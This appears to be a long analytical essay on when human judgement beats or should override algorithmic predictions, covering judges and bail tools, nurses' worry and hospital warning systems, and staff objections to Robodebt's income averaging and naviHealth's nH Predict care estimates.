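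Judges might still care more about violence than about missed appointments, so the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. On that measure, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool. The results changed little when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which partly answers the worry that arrests reflect where police choose to look. Within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the tool.

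A judge may release a single mother who is a slightly worse risk than the next defendant, because she would lose her children or her job if jailed. The researchers mention family and employment as possible unofficial aims, but none of the groupings they checked would reveal them. The law there did not permit such a choice, though many people would think better of the judge for making it. Such kindness could explain some of the excess misconduct, but not why judges treated an out-of-state address as a warning sign.

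Other aims don't justify the football results, because no theory of justice makes a juvenile's sentence depend on a game. They don't justify the Kentucky pattern either, unless the Black defendants differed in some legally relevant way from white defendants with the same score.

A court that accepted these findings might want to require the 90 per cent of judges to follow the tool and leave the other 10 per cent free. It would struggle to do so, because nearly three and a half years of records were not enough to identify with confidence which group each judge belonged to. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, including facts about those defendants that the tool leaves out. They also suggest adding the information that the best judges use to the tool. Adding it would help defendants whose judge is careless, but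 it would also give careful judges fewer reasons to override the tool.

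## Nurses' worry and hospital warning systems

A nurse's unease about a patient usually comes from something about the patient, unlike the Louisiana judges' disappointment over a football result, which had nothing to do with their cases. Hospitals also find out within hours or days whether the patient got worse, so researchers can measure how well nurses' worry predicts deterioration.

Many hospitals formally recognize a nurse's worry as a reason to call for help. If a patient on an ordinary ward starts to deteriorate, the nurse can call a rapid response team, whose members have intensive-care experience, to the bedside. Hospitals set thresholds for these calls based on vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate. Some also let nurses call because of worry alone, while others count worry only alongside abnormal readings, or not at all.

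### What the worry rests on

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of what makes nurses worry. They reduced the 170 terms they found to 37 signs in ten groups. Most of these signs are things a colleague could look for, such as a patient who cannot finish a sentence, has cold feet, keeps pressing the buzzer, or isn't eating when others would be after the same operation. The tenth group is a gut feeling that the nurse cannot explain.

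Many of the signs are changes in the patient, such as skin a little paler than yesterday. A nurse who has just met a quiet patient can't tell whether he is always quiet or has stopped talking. In *When Nurses Worry*, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 articles and likewise concluded that worry depends on knowing the patient.

In the review, nurses who were interviewed described gut feelings, patients who said they felt unwell, and patients who just looked wrong, but none of these signs appeared in the studies of calls nurses had actually made because of worry. Perhaps nurses gave the team reasons that a doctor would accept, or perhaps a vague feeling seldom leads to a call. Nurses are also more likely to remember, and so to mention in interviews, the hunches that turned out to be right.

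### Whether worry adds to the vital signs

The Dutch researchers turned nine of the ten groups into a checklist, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score, and left out the tenth, gut feeling. Nurses on three surgical wards filled it in for 3,522 patients, every shift and whenever they were worried. Of these patients, 102 died unexpectedly or had an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care. *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) found that among patients whose vital signs had barely changed, nurses had expressed worry more often about those who went on to deteriorate.

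Predictors can be compared by how often they give a higher score to a patient who deteriorated than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In these patients, the vital signs reached 0.86, the nine indicators 0.85, and the two combined 0.91. The nurses' indicators therefore predicted deterioration about as well as the vital signs did, and they added information that the vital signs missed.

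Nurses often worried about a patient without calling a doctor. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) reports that in one year, nurses expressed worry on 605 of the 18,727 occasions when vital signs were normal. They called a doctor on only 62 of those 605 occasions. More than half of the calls led to an intervention that the patient needed, which is a high proportion for patients with normal readings. But nurses probably called about the patients who worried them most, so the other 543 worries may have been less reliable.

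Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, tested worry on its own at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Nurses on four wards scored each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and whenever their view changed, covering 31,159 patient-shifts. They identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who did not know the nurse's score examined each case, and a majority confirmed 380 (77 per cent). The figure was 68 per cent for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79 per cent for the others.

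The usual risk of a move to intensive care was 0.15 per cent per day, but it rose to 2.6 per cent after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8 per cent after a 4. Worry itself partly causes these moves, because a worried nurse calls a doctor, who may order one. The reviewers' verdicts are better evidence, although they cover only the patients nurses had worried about and so provide little information about those whom nurses missed.

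A second nurse scored 611 of the patient-shifts, and the two nurses agreed on whether the patient was deteriorating in 93 per cent of cases. That is little more than chance would produce, because very few patients were deteriorating. Two nurses who each picked 4 per cent of patients at random would agree about 92 per cent of the time.

The most favourable result comes from a small Belgian study. *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) compared a nine-item intuition scale with the National Early Warning Score, a standard score based on vital signs. Ten of the 313 patients died, needed an emergency resuscitation call or had an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. The intuition scale had flagged nine of them and the vital-sign score three, but the intuition scale also raised 22 false alarms, compared with eight. Ten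 events are too few to establish how much better the scale is. Nurses could also choose to fill it in when they were already worried, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

### From a reading to the bedside

In a warning system, software or a nurse converts the patient's readings into points and adds them up. In one common version, a pulse between 111 and 129 is worth two points, and a total above four means high risk. In the Belgian hospital, the process worked as follows:

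1. A nurse measures six vital signs with a portable monitor and enters whether the patient is receiving oxygen. She does this at least every eight hours, and every four hours on the first day after surgery.
2. The monitor calculates the score, but only if all seven entries are complete.
3. The screen shows what the hospital's protocol requires at that score, and the monitor sends the data to the patient's electronic record.
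4. The nurse calls the rapid response team if the score or her own concern warrants it.
5. A doctor with experience in critical care examines the patient, who may then get treatment on the ward, a bed in intensive care or end-of-life care.

The system can miss a patient at any of these steps. The patient may get worse between measurements, or the illness may not show in the readings. A commentary on the Belgian scale, *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, gives the example of someone having a heart attack whose vital-sign score stays below 5.

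A good prediction also helps patients only if somebody responds to it usefully. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, software at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis used a previously validated algorithm and either sent its alerts to the rapid response team or hid them. Similar shares of patients in the two groups went to intensive care (17.8 and 18.2 per cent).

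### Sepsis alerts and the cost of crying wolf

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delayed treatment can be fatal. Many American hospitals have used a sepsis alert from Epic, a maker of electronic health records. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the alert against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

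Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so it would have missed 1,709 cases and given 6,128 false alarms. Clinicians were already treating most of the 843. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 identified a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an old version.

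One argument for a sensitive alert is that a missed case can kill a patient, while a false alarm takes up only a few minutes. But if nurses spent five minutes on each of the 6,128 false alarms, they would lose about 510 hours with other patients. They would also learn to expect nothing from an alert. If 12 per cent of alerts are right, a nurse has about a 28 per cent chance of checking ten in a row and finding no sepsis (0.88^10).

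A nurse is unlikely to learn from experience which alerts to trust. If she acts on an alert and the patient recovers quickly, she may never know whether the alert was right. The natural shortcut is to look at the patient and dismiss the alert if he seems well. This filters out many false alarms, but it also discards the most useful alerts, those for patients who are in danger but do not yet look ill.

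Responding to an alert can also require tact. At Duke University Hospital, nurses monitored a sepsis model's scores and called doctors in the emergency department about high-risk patients. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how these nurses had to find ways to raise a score with doctors who had not asked for it.

### Feeling as work on two psychiatric wards

Egher, Carboni and Wehrens (2025), in *The Role of Affective Labour in Expertise*, call this kind of effort affective labour, work that produces or changes feelings in oneself or others. Their example is a pilot that Carboni observed from July to October 2022 in two acute clinics of a Dutch psychiatric hospital. An algorithm searched nurses' notes for words that had preceded violent incidents between 2017 and 2019, then gave each patient a daily risk score between 0 and 1. One clinic sent the scores only to its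 psychiatrist and coordinator, for fear that the scores would become self-fulfilling. The other sent all staff a ranked list.

The nurses interpreted aggression differently from patient to patient. A raised voice might be a threat from one man and a sign of low blood sugar in another. They also asked what had provoked the patient, including whether their own behaviour had. To do this they had to stay calm and sympathetic, and notice their own feelings without letting them take over. They also considered colleagues' feelings, for example if one had recently been through a violent incident.

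Nurses and psychiatrists never wrote down some of what they knew. They told one another about a warning sign by imitating a patient's face, sounds or movements. An algorithm that reads only notes cannot use this knowledge, even with better software.

The nurses were curious about the algorithm, and some tried to guess how their wording affected its score. They had hoped it would replace burdensome risk forms. But they left the score out of handovers and treatment discussions, so it had little influence on their work. This kept their judgement intact, but it also meant that staff had no routine occasion to identify patients whose scores differed from their own assessments.

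The article is a position piece based on one pilot, and it doesn't test who predicted violence better. The clinics were also short of permanent staff and brought in less experienced temporary nurses every day. A temporary nurse doesn't know what is normal for a patient, so without a score she has the least information for judging risk. Wrongly fearing a patient can have serious consequences, because staff may put him in an isolation cell or sedate him by force.

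### Reading concern from the record

CONCERN, an American warning system, infers nurses' worry from how they keep patient records. Its designers had noticed that nurses check a patient more often and write more about him when they are worried. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, colleagues rarely look at those entries. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describe how the system turns the pattern of recording into a signal for the whole team.

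The inputs include:

- how often nurses record vital signs and add comments to them
- how often they write notes, and what the notes contain
- medicines that nurses gave only because the patient needed them at the time
- medicines that nurses withheld
- the time of each of these actions

CONCERN relies more on what nurses do than on what they measure. A pulse of 60 counts as normal in an ordinary warning score, but CONCERN uses the fact that a nurse took the pulse at three in the morning, when no reading was due.

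Every hour, the software combines the previous 12 hours of entries into a score, using weights learned from earlier patients who died, had a cardiac arrest, developed sepsis or needed urgent help. Doctors and nurses see a coloured circle beside the patient's name. Green means low risk, yellow means raised risk without clear signs of deterioration, and red means the patient is probably already deteriorating. Clicking on the circle shows which factors produced it. The software has no alarm because clinicians told the designers they did not want interruptions. The designers limited red to 2 or 3 per cent of patients. In tests on old records, the software picked up deterioration 42 hours earlier than a standard vital-sign score.

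### What the CONCERN trial found

The researchers then ran a year-long trial in two health systems. They randomly assigned whole hospital units, rather than individual patients or clinicians, to limit mixing between the two groups as clinicians moved between units. In the control units, the software ran but staff did not see its colours. The protocol planned for 86 units, but the trial covered 74, with more than 60,000 patients.

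Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports that, compared with patients in the control units, those whose teams saw the circles had a 35.6 per cent lower risk of death, an 11.2 per cent shorter stay and a 7.5 per cent lower risk of sepsis. They also had a 24.9 per cent higher risk of an unplanned move to intensive care. The average stay fell by more than half a day, according to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

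The 35.6 per cent fall in deaths is relative. When planning the trial, the researchers expected about 37.5 deaths for every 10,000 days that patients spent in hospital. A reduction of that size would mean about 13 fewer deaths per 10,000 days, which is still a very large effect for a warning displayed as a coloured circle.

The rise in transfers to intensive care could explain the lives saved, if teams moved patients while treatment could still help. But the protocol had listed these transfers among the bad outcomes the system was supposed to reduce, so this explanation came after the result. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher who admired the study, asked in UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* whether each rescue "was ever going to be needed". Some of the extra patients might have recovered on the ward, and each took up a scarce intensive-care bed.

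The trial tested a package, since units with the display also got training, posters and local staff who promoted the system. Doctors may have paid more attention to nurses because the hospital had just told them that nurses' concerns matter. The comparison shows that the package worked better than usual care, but not how much of the benefit came from the recording patterns.

In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026), which two of CONCERN's developers co-authored, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues isolated the patterns. They used records from intensive-care units in 208 American hospitals to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead.

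| What the model used | Share of these patients it flagged | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 12% |
| How often nurses recorded things | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

The combination did best, as in the Dutch study. It gave fewer than three false alarms for each correct one, compared with about seven for vital signs alone and about four for recording frequency alone. It still missed almost three quarters of the patients. The model was simpler than CONCERN's, and nurses in intensive care, unlike those on an ordinary ward, already watch everyone closely.

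Nurses also record vital signs frequently for reasons other than worry. In the Belgian hospital, a high vital-sign score was a reason to measure a patient more often, so a model trained there on recording frequency would partly reproduce that score.

### When the nurse watches the circle

CONCERN works because nurses act on their unease before they look at the score. Suppose a nurse passes a patient at two in the morning and thinks he looks slightly wrong. If she hadn't checked the score, she would take an extra set of readings and write a comment, and the circle would turn yellow over the next few hours. But if she checks first and sees green, she may assume that a real problem would have changed the colour and move on without recording anything, so the circle stays green.

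The opposite can happen too. A red circle leads nurses to check a patient more often, and the extra entries help keep it red. A nurse who has noticed this may also take readings she doesn't need so that a doctor will come. That might be a sensible way to get a sick patient attention, but it would make the colour less informative for everyone else.

Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that staff might overlook patients with a green circle. They trained clinicians to treat the colour as extra information, and set aside the first phase of the trial to study how staff adapted. The fall in deaths suggests that reliance on the circle did not ruin the signal within a year. It is less reassuring about nurses who have never worked without the circle, or about wards too short-staffed to take extra readings, where all the patients would look safer than they are. Monitors that record vital signs automatically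 would also weaken the signal, since a reading would no longer reflect anyone's decision to take it.

Hospitals could check for this by hiding the score in a few units. If nurses elsewhere started making fewer unscheduled entries about patients who later deteriorated, or if the score became less accurate only where staff could see it, the likely cause would be reliance on the score.

### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

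The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman came from the two schools of thought on intuition that Snow described. Klein's school values intuition, while Kahneman's studies its errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed and found less disagreement than they expected. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide, because people can be just as sure of a hunch when neither condition holds.

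A ward nurse comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. Many patients with failing hearts or lungs show similar signs, and the nurse often learns the outcome during the same shift. Romero-Brufau and colleagues also make this argument. In their study, reviewers confirmed one deterioration for every 82 patient-shifts, so a nurse with five patients would see one about every 16 shifts. Transfers to intensive care were one-fifth as common. A nurse would therefore see enough deteriorations in a year to learn from them. This fits the lower accuracy of nurses in their first year, although the study did not follow the same nurses as they gained experience.

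The psychiatric nurses have a harder time learning whether their fears were justified. Violence usually follows its warning signs quickly, if it comes at all. But if a nurse's fear leads to sedation, she doesn't find out whether the patient would have hit anyone.

A child-protection screener has much less reason to trust a hunch about a family's future than a nurse has to trust her worry about a patient. The screener hears about the child second-hand, from a caller who may be frightened or vindictive, and what happens over the next two years depends on relatives, money and the agency's own decisions. Like Allegheny County's screeners before the tool arrived, she may also never learn what became of the family. She could still become good at parts of the job, such as noticing when a caller is holding something back, if later questions soon show whether she was right, but that would not make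 her a good judge of which child will come to harm. An agency could help her improve by telling her what investigators found, whereas nurses on a ward see what happens to their patients without anyone having to arrange it.

### What a feeling can cost

A nurse's worry can combine how a patient looks and smells with a memory of the night before, details that no field in the record contains, but the nurse then has to convince somebody else. At the Mayo Clinic, when worry rose to its highest level during a shift, nurses called a doctor or another senior clinician in 98 per cent of cases. That person came to the bedside in only 43 per cent, though some may have dealt with the problem by telephone. Byrne and colleagues report that fear of speaking up holds nurses back, and that in one earlier study many did not call the team even though they were worried and knew the patient met the criteria.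 A professional duty to raise concerns does not much help nurses who expect a doctor to belittle those concerns.

A checklist such as the Dutch one gives a nurse words that a doctor will recognise, and lets a colleague check what she saw. It also makes nurses' judgements easier to compare. Its drawback is the loss of gut feeling, which the designers left out because it comes without a reason.

Nurses' worry may also be less reliable for some patients. The Dutch studies included only native speakers, so they cannot show how well nurses judge patients who struggle to describe how they feel. Several of the signs in the 2015 review involve paleness or a loss of pink in the skin, which is harder to see on dark skin. If nurses watch some groups less closely, a system like CONCERN will rate those patients as safer. Its designers checked for racial disparities and adjusted the score, but an adjustment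 based on past records cannot supply observations that nurses never made.

The guidance for the National Early Warning Score deals with part of this. A worried clinician should call for help whatever the score, but feeling calm is no reason to ignore a high one. This rule is sensible on a medical ward, where a mistaken worry usually leads only to an unneeded doctor's visit, while a patient may die if a clinician is wrongly calm. It is harder to defend where acting on a worry can itself do harm. In the psychiatric clinics, a mistaken worry could put a man in an isolation cell, and at a child-abuse hotline it sends an investigator to a family that did not need one.

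## Staff objections to Robodebt and to naviHealth's care predictions

Some staff at the Australian welfare department that ran Robodebt, and at naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing-home care, reported that an automated estimate was wrong about people whose cases they knew. By their accounts, nothing changed. They found it much harder to get a response than a nurse who worries about a patient, who can usually get somebody to look at him even if the doctor is slow to come. The estimates saved money for the Australian government and for American insurers, so accepting the objections would have been expensive.

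### Debts from an average

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The department compared the earnings people reported while on benefits with their pay in tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave annual totals. The department therefore spread the year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

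Suppose a woman earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, or $1,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the second half and correctly reports no earnings. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), she appears to have been overpaid 0.5 × (500 − 100) = $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total, even though she owes nothing.

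Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but the wrong one for people who move in and out of work. These people are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who found a mismatch could investigate it, for example by asking the employer for fortnightly pay figures, before deciding whether the person owed anything. Under the scheme, the department put the mismatch to the recipient and used the average if she could not disprove it. The Canberra Times describes collecting the evidence as an enormous and often impossible effort. Officers handled the first version by hand, and its successor moved the exchange online. Staff no longer had to find out when the money was earned, or be satisfied that a debt existed before asking for repayment.

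### What Colleen Taylor told her department

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and to the department's Compliance Help Desk about averaging. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her messages, in which she wrote, "We are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", and called this a request to "commit a fraudulent act".

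A hotline screener who discounts a risk score is judging what may happen to one family, and she may be wrong. Taylor's objection needed much less judgement. She said officers had evidence showing there was no debt, which a colleague could have checked with a payslip and a calculator. Her objection also applied well beyond her own files, because every officer given the same instruction would make the same mistake.

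She thought officers had a basic duty not to claim money that people did not owe or take part in a deception. According to The Canberra Times, she warned that the government was "stealing" from the most vulnerable, and she came to see the public service as callously indifferent to the people it served. She wanted the department to apply the benefit rules to what people had really earned. This is citizen orientation, though it did not involve bending rules out of sympathy.

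Another compliance officer, who worked on the rollout from May to December 2015, gave evidence to the Royal Commission under the pseudonym Craig Simpson. He said he could count on one hand the cases he had handled that showed any sign of dishonesty, and that most people had made a mistake in reporting their income. His evidence casts doubt on the scheme's stated purpose of catching welfare fraud, though it covers only one officer's cases and he gave it years later. Taylor's messages are better evidence of what the department could have known, because she wrote them at the time.

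More senior people also had doubts. Before the scheme began, an official named Kimber drafted an email warning that the proposal was "not supported by current policy or legislation", wording that was later toned down. In December 2016 the tax office wrote to the department with concerns about how it was using tax data. In 2018 the department's secretary, its most senior official, raised the scheme's lawfulness with its chief counsel, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026). Robodebt continued until 2019, so Taylor's junior rank cannot be the whole reason her warning failed.

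Taylor retired in July 2017. The next month, averaging resumed after an interruption. The public service commissioner later found that Kathryn Campbell, the secretary at the time, had caused averaging to resume when she knew, or should have known, that the resulting debts might be inaccurate.

### How Robodebt ended

The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, in a case brought by a benefit recipient. Jones reports in *Fearful and forceless* that the department had by then raised $1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, an average of about $4,000 each. According to The New Daily (2023), more than $750 million was wrongly recovered from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from the scheme, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

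The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, as saying that "dishonesty and collusion" had kept the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the next government said that ministers had dismissed or ignored concerns from public servants, victims and legal experts for almost five years. That government had promised the inquiry during its election campaign, so it had a political interest in making this claim, but the evidence from Taylor and others supports it.

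In 2020 the government settled a class action brought by people who had received debt notices, agreeing to pay $112 million in compensation on top of refunds. In 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million.

Findings against officials did not come until 2024, when the public service commissioner found that Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times and her successor, Renée Leon, 13 times. Campbell's breaches included failing to respond adequately to whistleblower complaints and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme (The New Daily, 2024). These two breaches are the most relevant to Taylor's experience because they show that mishandling staff objections can itself be misconduct.

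The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) first declined to investigate the six officials whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, in a statement reproduced in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. The NACC later took up the referrals and reported in March 2026. In Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, a commentator complained that the NACC had heard all 39 witnesses in private. The commentator also read the report as all but exonerating Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister when the government adopted the scheme.

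### How nH Predict estimates a stay

The American case concerns older people who leave hospital but are not well enough to go home. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. More than 31 million people instead get their Medicare benefits through private insurers, under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. Several of these insurers hired the company naviHealth to manage nursing home stays. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

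The company's prediction tool, nH Predict, uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of six million patients. It then produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. This description comes from an investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health-news outlet STAT, which appears in their *Finalist* entry on the Pulitzer Prizes site.

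Such an estimate can be accurate on average but wrong for many individual patients. If three similar patients need 10, 15 and 25 days of care, the average is about 17. An insurer that stops paying on day 17 saves nothing on the first two patients and doesn't cover the last eight days the third needs.

Ross and Herman describe two patients in the third position. The tool estimated that Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her notes recorded that she was in severe pain and could not dress or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth doctor had cited that estimate in asserting that she no longer qualified. The tool predicted a 15-day stay for Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg. Her surgeon's order to keep weight off it for at least six weeks was as clear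 an exception as Meehl's broken leg, but UnitedHealthcare stopped paying soon after the 15 days had passed.

Cases that reporters choose can't show how often this happened. The opposite mistake was also common in the past, because nursing homes made good profits by keeping patients as long as possible, so an insurer has a reason to question a clinician who asks for more time. But naviHealth has published no studies of the tool's performance, so outsiders can't tell whether staff who disagreed with it were usually right.

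### A one per cent target

In 2021, naviHealth employees complained internally that people higher up overruled them when they tried to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several cases involved patients who still needed daily infusions to treat infections. "It's still happening," one employee wrote in a message that Ross and Herman obtained.

Employees said the technology was taking over their medical discretion, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry for the series. Herman said in KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024) that some of them spoke of a "moral crisis" in which the company unfairly denied care. Like Taylor, who had objected to raising debts against the evidence, these employees objected to being pressured to act as if a patient were well when they could see she was still ill.

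Some of that pressure came from an overall company target, recorded in internal documents, to keep stays in 2023 within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm had projected. Former employees said they could be disciplined or dismissed for missing the target among their own patients, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. The documents are firmer evidence than these accounts, since the former employees may have had grievances.

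The effect of such a target depends on how many patients it covers. In a hypothetical case, an employee has 40 patients with predicted stays of 16 days each. The total is 640 days, so a 1 per cent allowance is 6.4 days. If one patient with an infection needs another 14 days, that is more than twice the allowance, and the employee can meet the target only if other patients leave earlier than predicted.

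Suppose also that the predictions are right on average but individual stays typically run eight days longer or shorter than predicted. Chance alone would then shift the total for 40 patients by about 8 × √40 ≈ 51 days, or 8 per cent. An employee who judged every case perfectly would come within 1 per cent of the predicted total only about one time in ten. For 10,000 patients, the shift would be about 8 × √10,000 = 800 days out of 160,000, or half of 1 per cent. A company could therefore meet such a target overall without anyone distorting a decision, but a single employee could meet it reliably only by discharging people according to the prediction.

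This resembles the homelessness model, where a shortage of housing places limited the number of overrides. Here the company set the limit, and it was so tight that it left almost no room for individual patients to differ from the forecast.

### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides who gets care. Its court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan for future needs. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and nursing homes. They may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physician medical directors reviews the case individually against Medicare's criteria. The company also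 points out that Congress wanted private Medicare plans to control costs, and that federal regulators expect them to check whether care is necessary.

In principle, this gives coordinators useful discretion, because they can extend a stay by themselves but only a doctor can end payment. Some laws require the same division.

The reported target would have affected how coordinators used that power to approve, because every extra day a coordinator allowed counted against her, while referring the case to a doctor did not. She could follow the rules and never deny anyone care, yet still refer patients she thought should stay. UnitedHealth's description of who signs a denial can therefore be accurate, but it does not show how much the prediction influenced the outcome. That would also depend on how the doctor handled the case, and in Walter's case the doctor cited the prediction.

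### The lawsuit in late 2026

The families of two dead patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company illegally used artificial intelligence "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care. More patients and families have since joined the suit.

A federal judge in Minnesota, John Tunheim, dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court has to determine whether they did, which is a narrower question than whether the tool was accurate or fair.

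In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins wrote in March that the parties could argue later about whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. She ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of performance reviews, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017, which it had resisted. Those records could show whether employees were penalized for approving longer stays, a claim that so far rests on STAT's reporting.

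Elkins also cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The insurer brought in the company and its tool together, so the increase could reflect the predictions, stricter reviewers, or both. The "90 per cent error rate" often quoted in coverage of the case is the plaintiffs' claim (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). Federal records do show that most denials of nursing-home care were eventually overturned, but patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of successful appeals would overstate the share of all denials that were wrong.

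The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of the tool since November 2019. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for permission and said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. Those dates may change, because on 1 September she extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and told the parties to propose new dates for the other steps (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). She also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop courts from awarding damages over prices that a regulator has accepted. This defence matters because the plaintiffs argue, among other things, that customers overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of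 Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026).

### What each route achieved

Workers who find a fault in a tool can override the tool, report the fault, act through a union, leave, or tell someone outside the organization. The table compares what is known about each option in the two cases.

| Route | Robodebt | naviHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Taylor said officers had to ignore evidence that there was no debt | Coordinators could approve longer stays, but employees reported that superiors blocked some attempts |
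| Reporting the fault | Taylor wrote to her supervisor and a help desk, and averaging continued | Employees complained in 2021 and said the problem persisted |
| Union action | The main public-service union criticised the scheme publicly, and it continued | No union role has come to light |
| Leaving | Taylor retired in July 2017, and averaging resumed the next month | Former employees described the target to reporters |
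| Telling outsiders | Staff gave evidence to the Royal Commission after the scheme had ended | STAT published internal documents, and a lawsuit followed |

Leaving did not by itself help claimants, and the department lost someone who understood the fault. But leaving can make it safer to speak out. Former naviHealth employees could describe the threat of dismissal without facing it themselves.

Disclosure achieved the most, but slowly. Seven years after Taylor wrote her messages, they became part of a public record that supported findings against her superiors. STAT's documents gave patients' lawyers something specific to ask for, and a court has now ordered UnitedHealth to produce the underlying records. Neither disclosure is known to have lengthened a patient's stay or cancelled a debt while the person was still waiting for a decision.

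### When an objection changes a decision

Patients and benefit recipients got decisions changed by going to judges. One judge called the decision on Walter "at best, speculative" and found she was owed payment for more than three weeks of treatment. Another ordered full payment for Millam's stay, which had cost almost $40,000. These judges could order the insurer to pay, did not answer to anyone who gained from the savings, and looked at each patient individually. Independence alone had not been enough in Millam's case, since an outside review organisation had already upheld the denial.

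Taylor and the naviHealth employees often had the same kind of evidence, but nobody they told had both the power to act on it and a duty to respond. A help desk can explain an instruction but usually cannot withdraw it. At naviHealth, the people who could approve an exception belonged to the organisation that had set the target. Among the four groups of influences that Sztandar-Sztanderska found in Poland, most of this would fall under policy and organisation. Training staff to spot errors better would have helped little, because they had already spotted them.

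An objection to a single case and an objection to the method also need different answers. A coordinator who thinks one patient needs another week should be able to approve it without a penalty, and a supervisor can check her reasons afterwards. Full freedom to override would not have solved Taylor's problem, because even if she had cancelled every false debt she handled, colleagues elsewhere would have kept raising them. Somebody needed to suspend averaging, or at least test it. The department could have taken 200 debts at random, obtained the fortnightly pay figures and counted how many debts disappeared. That would have taken a few weeks and shown whether she was right.

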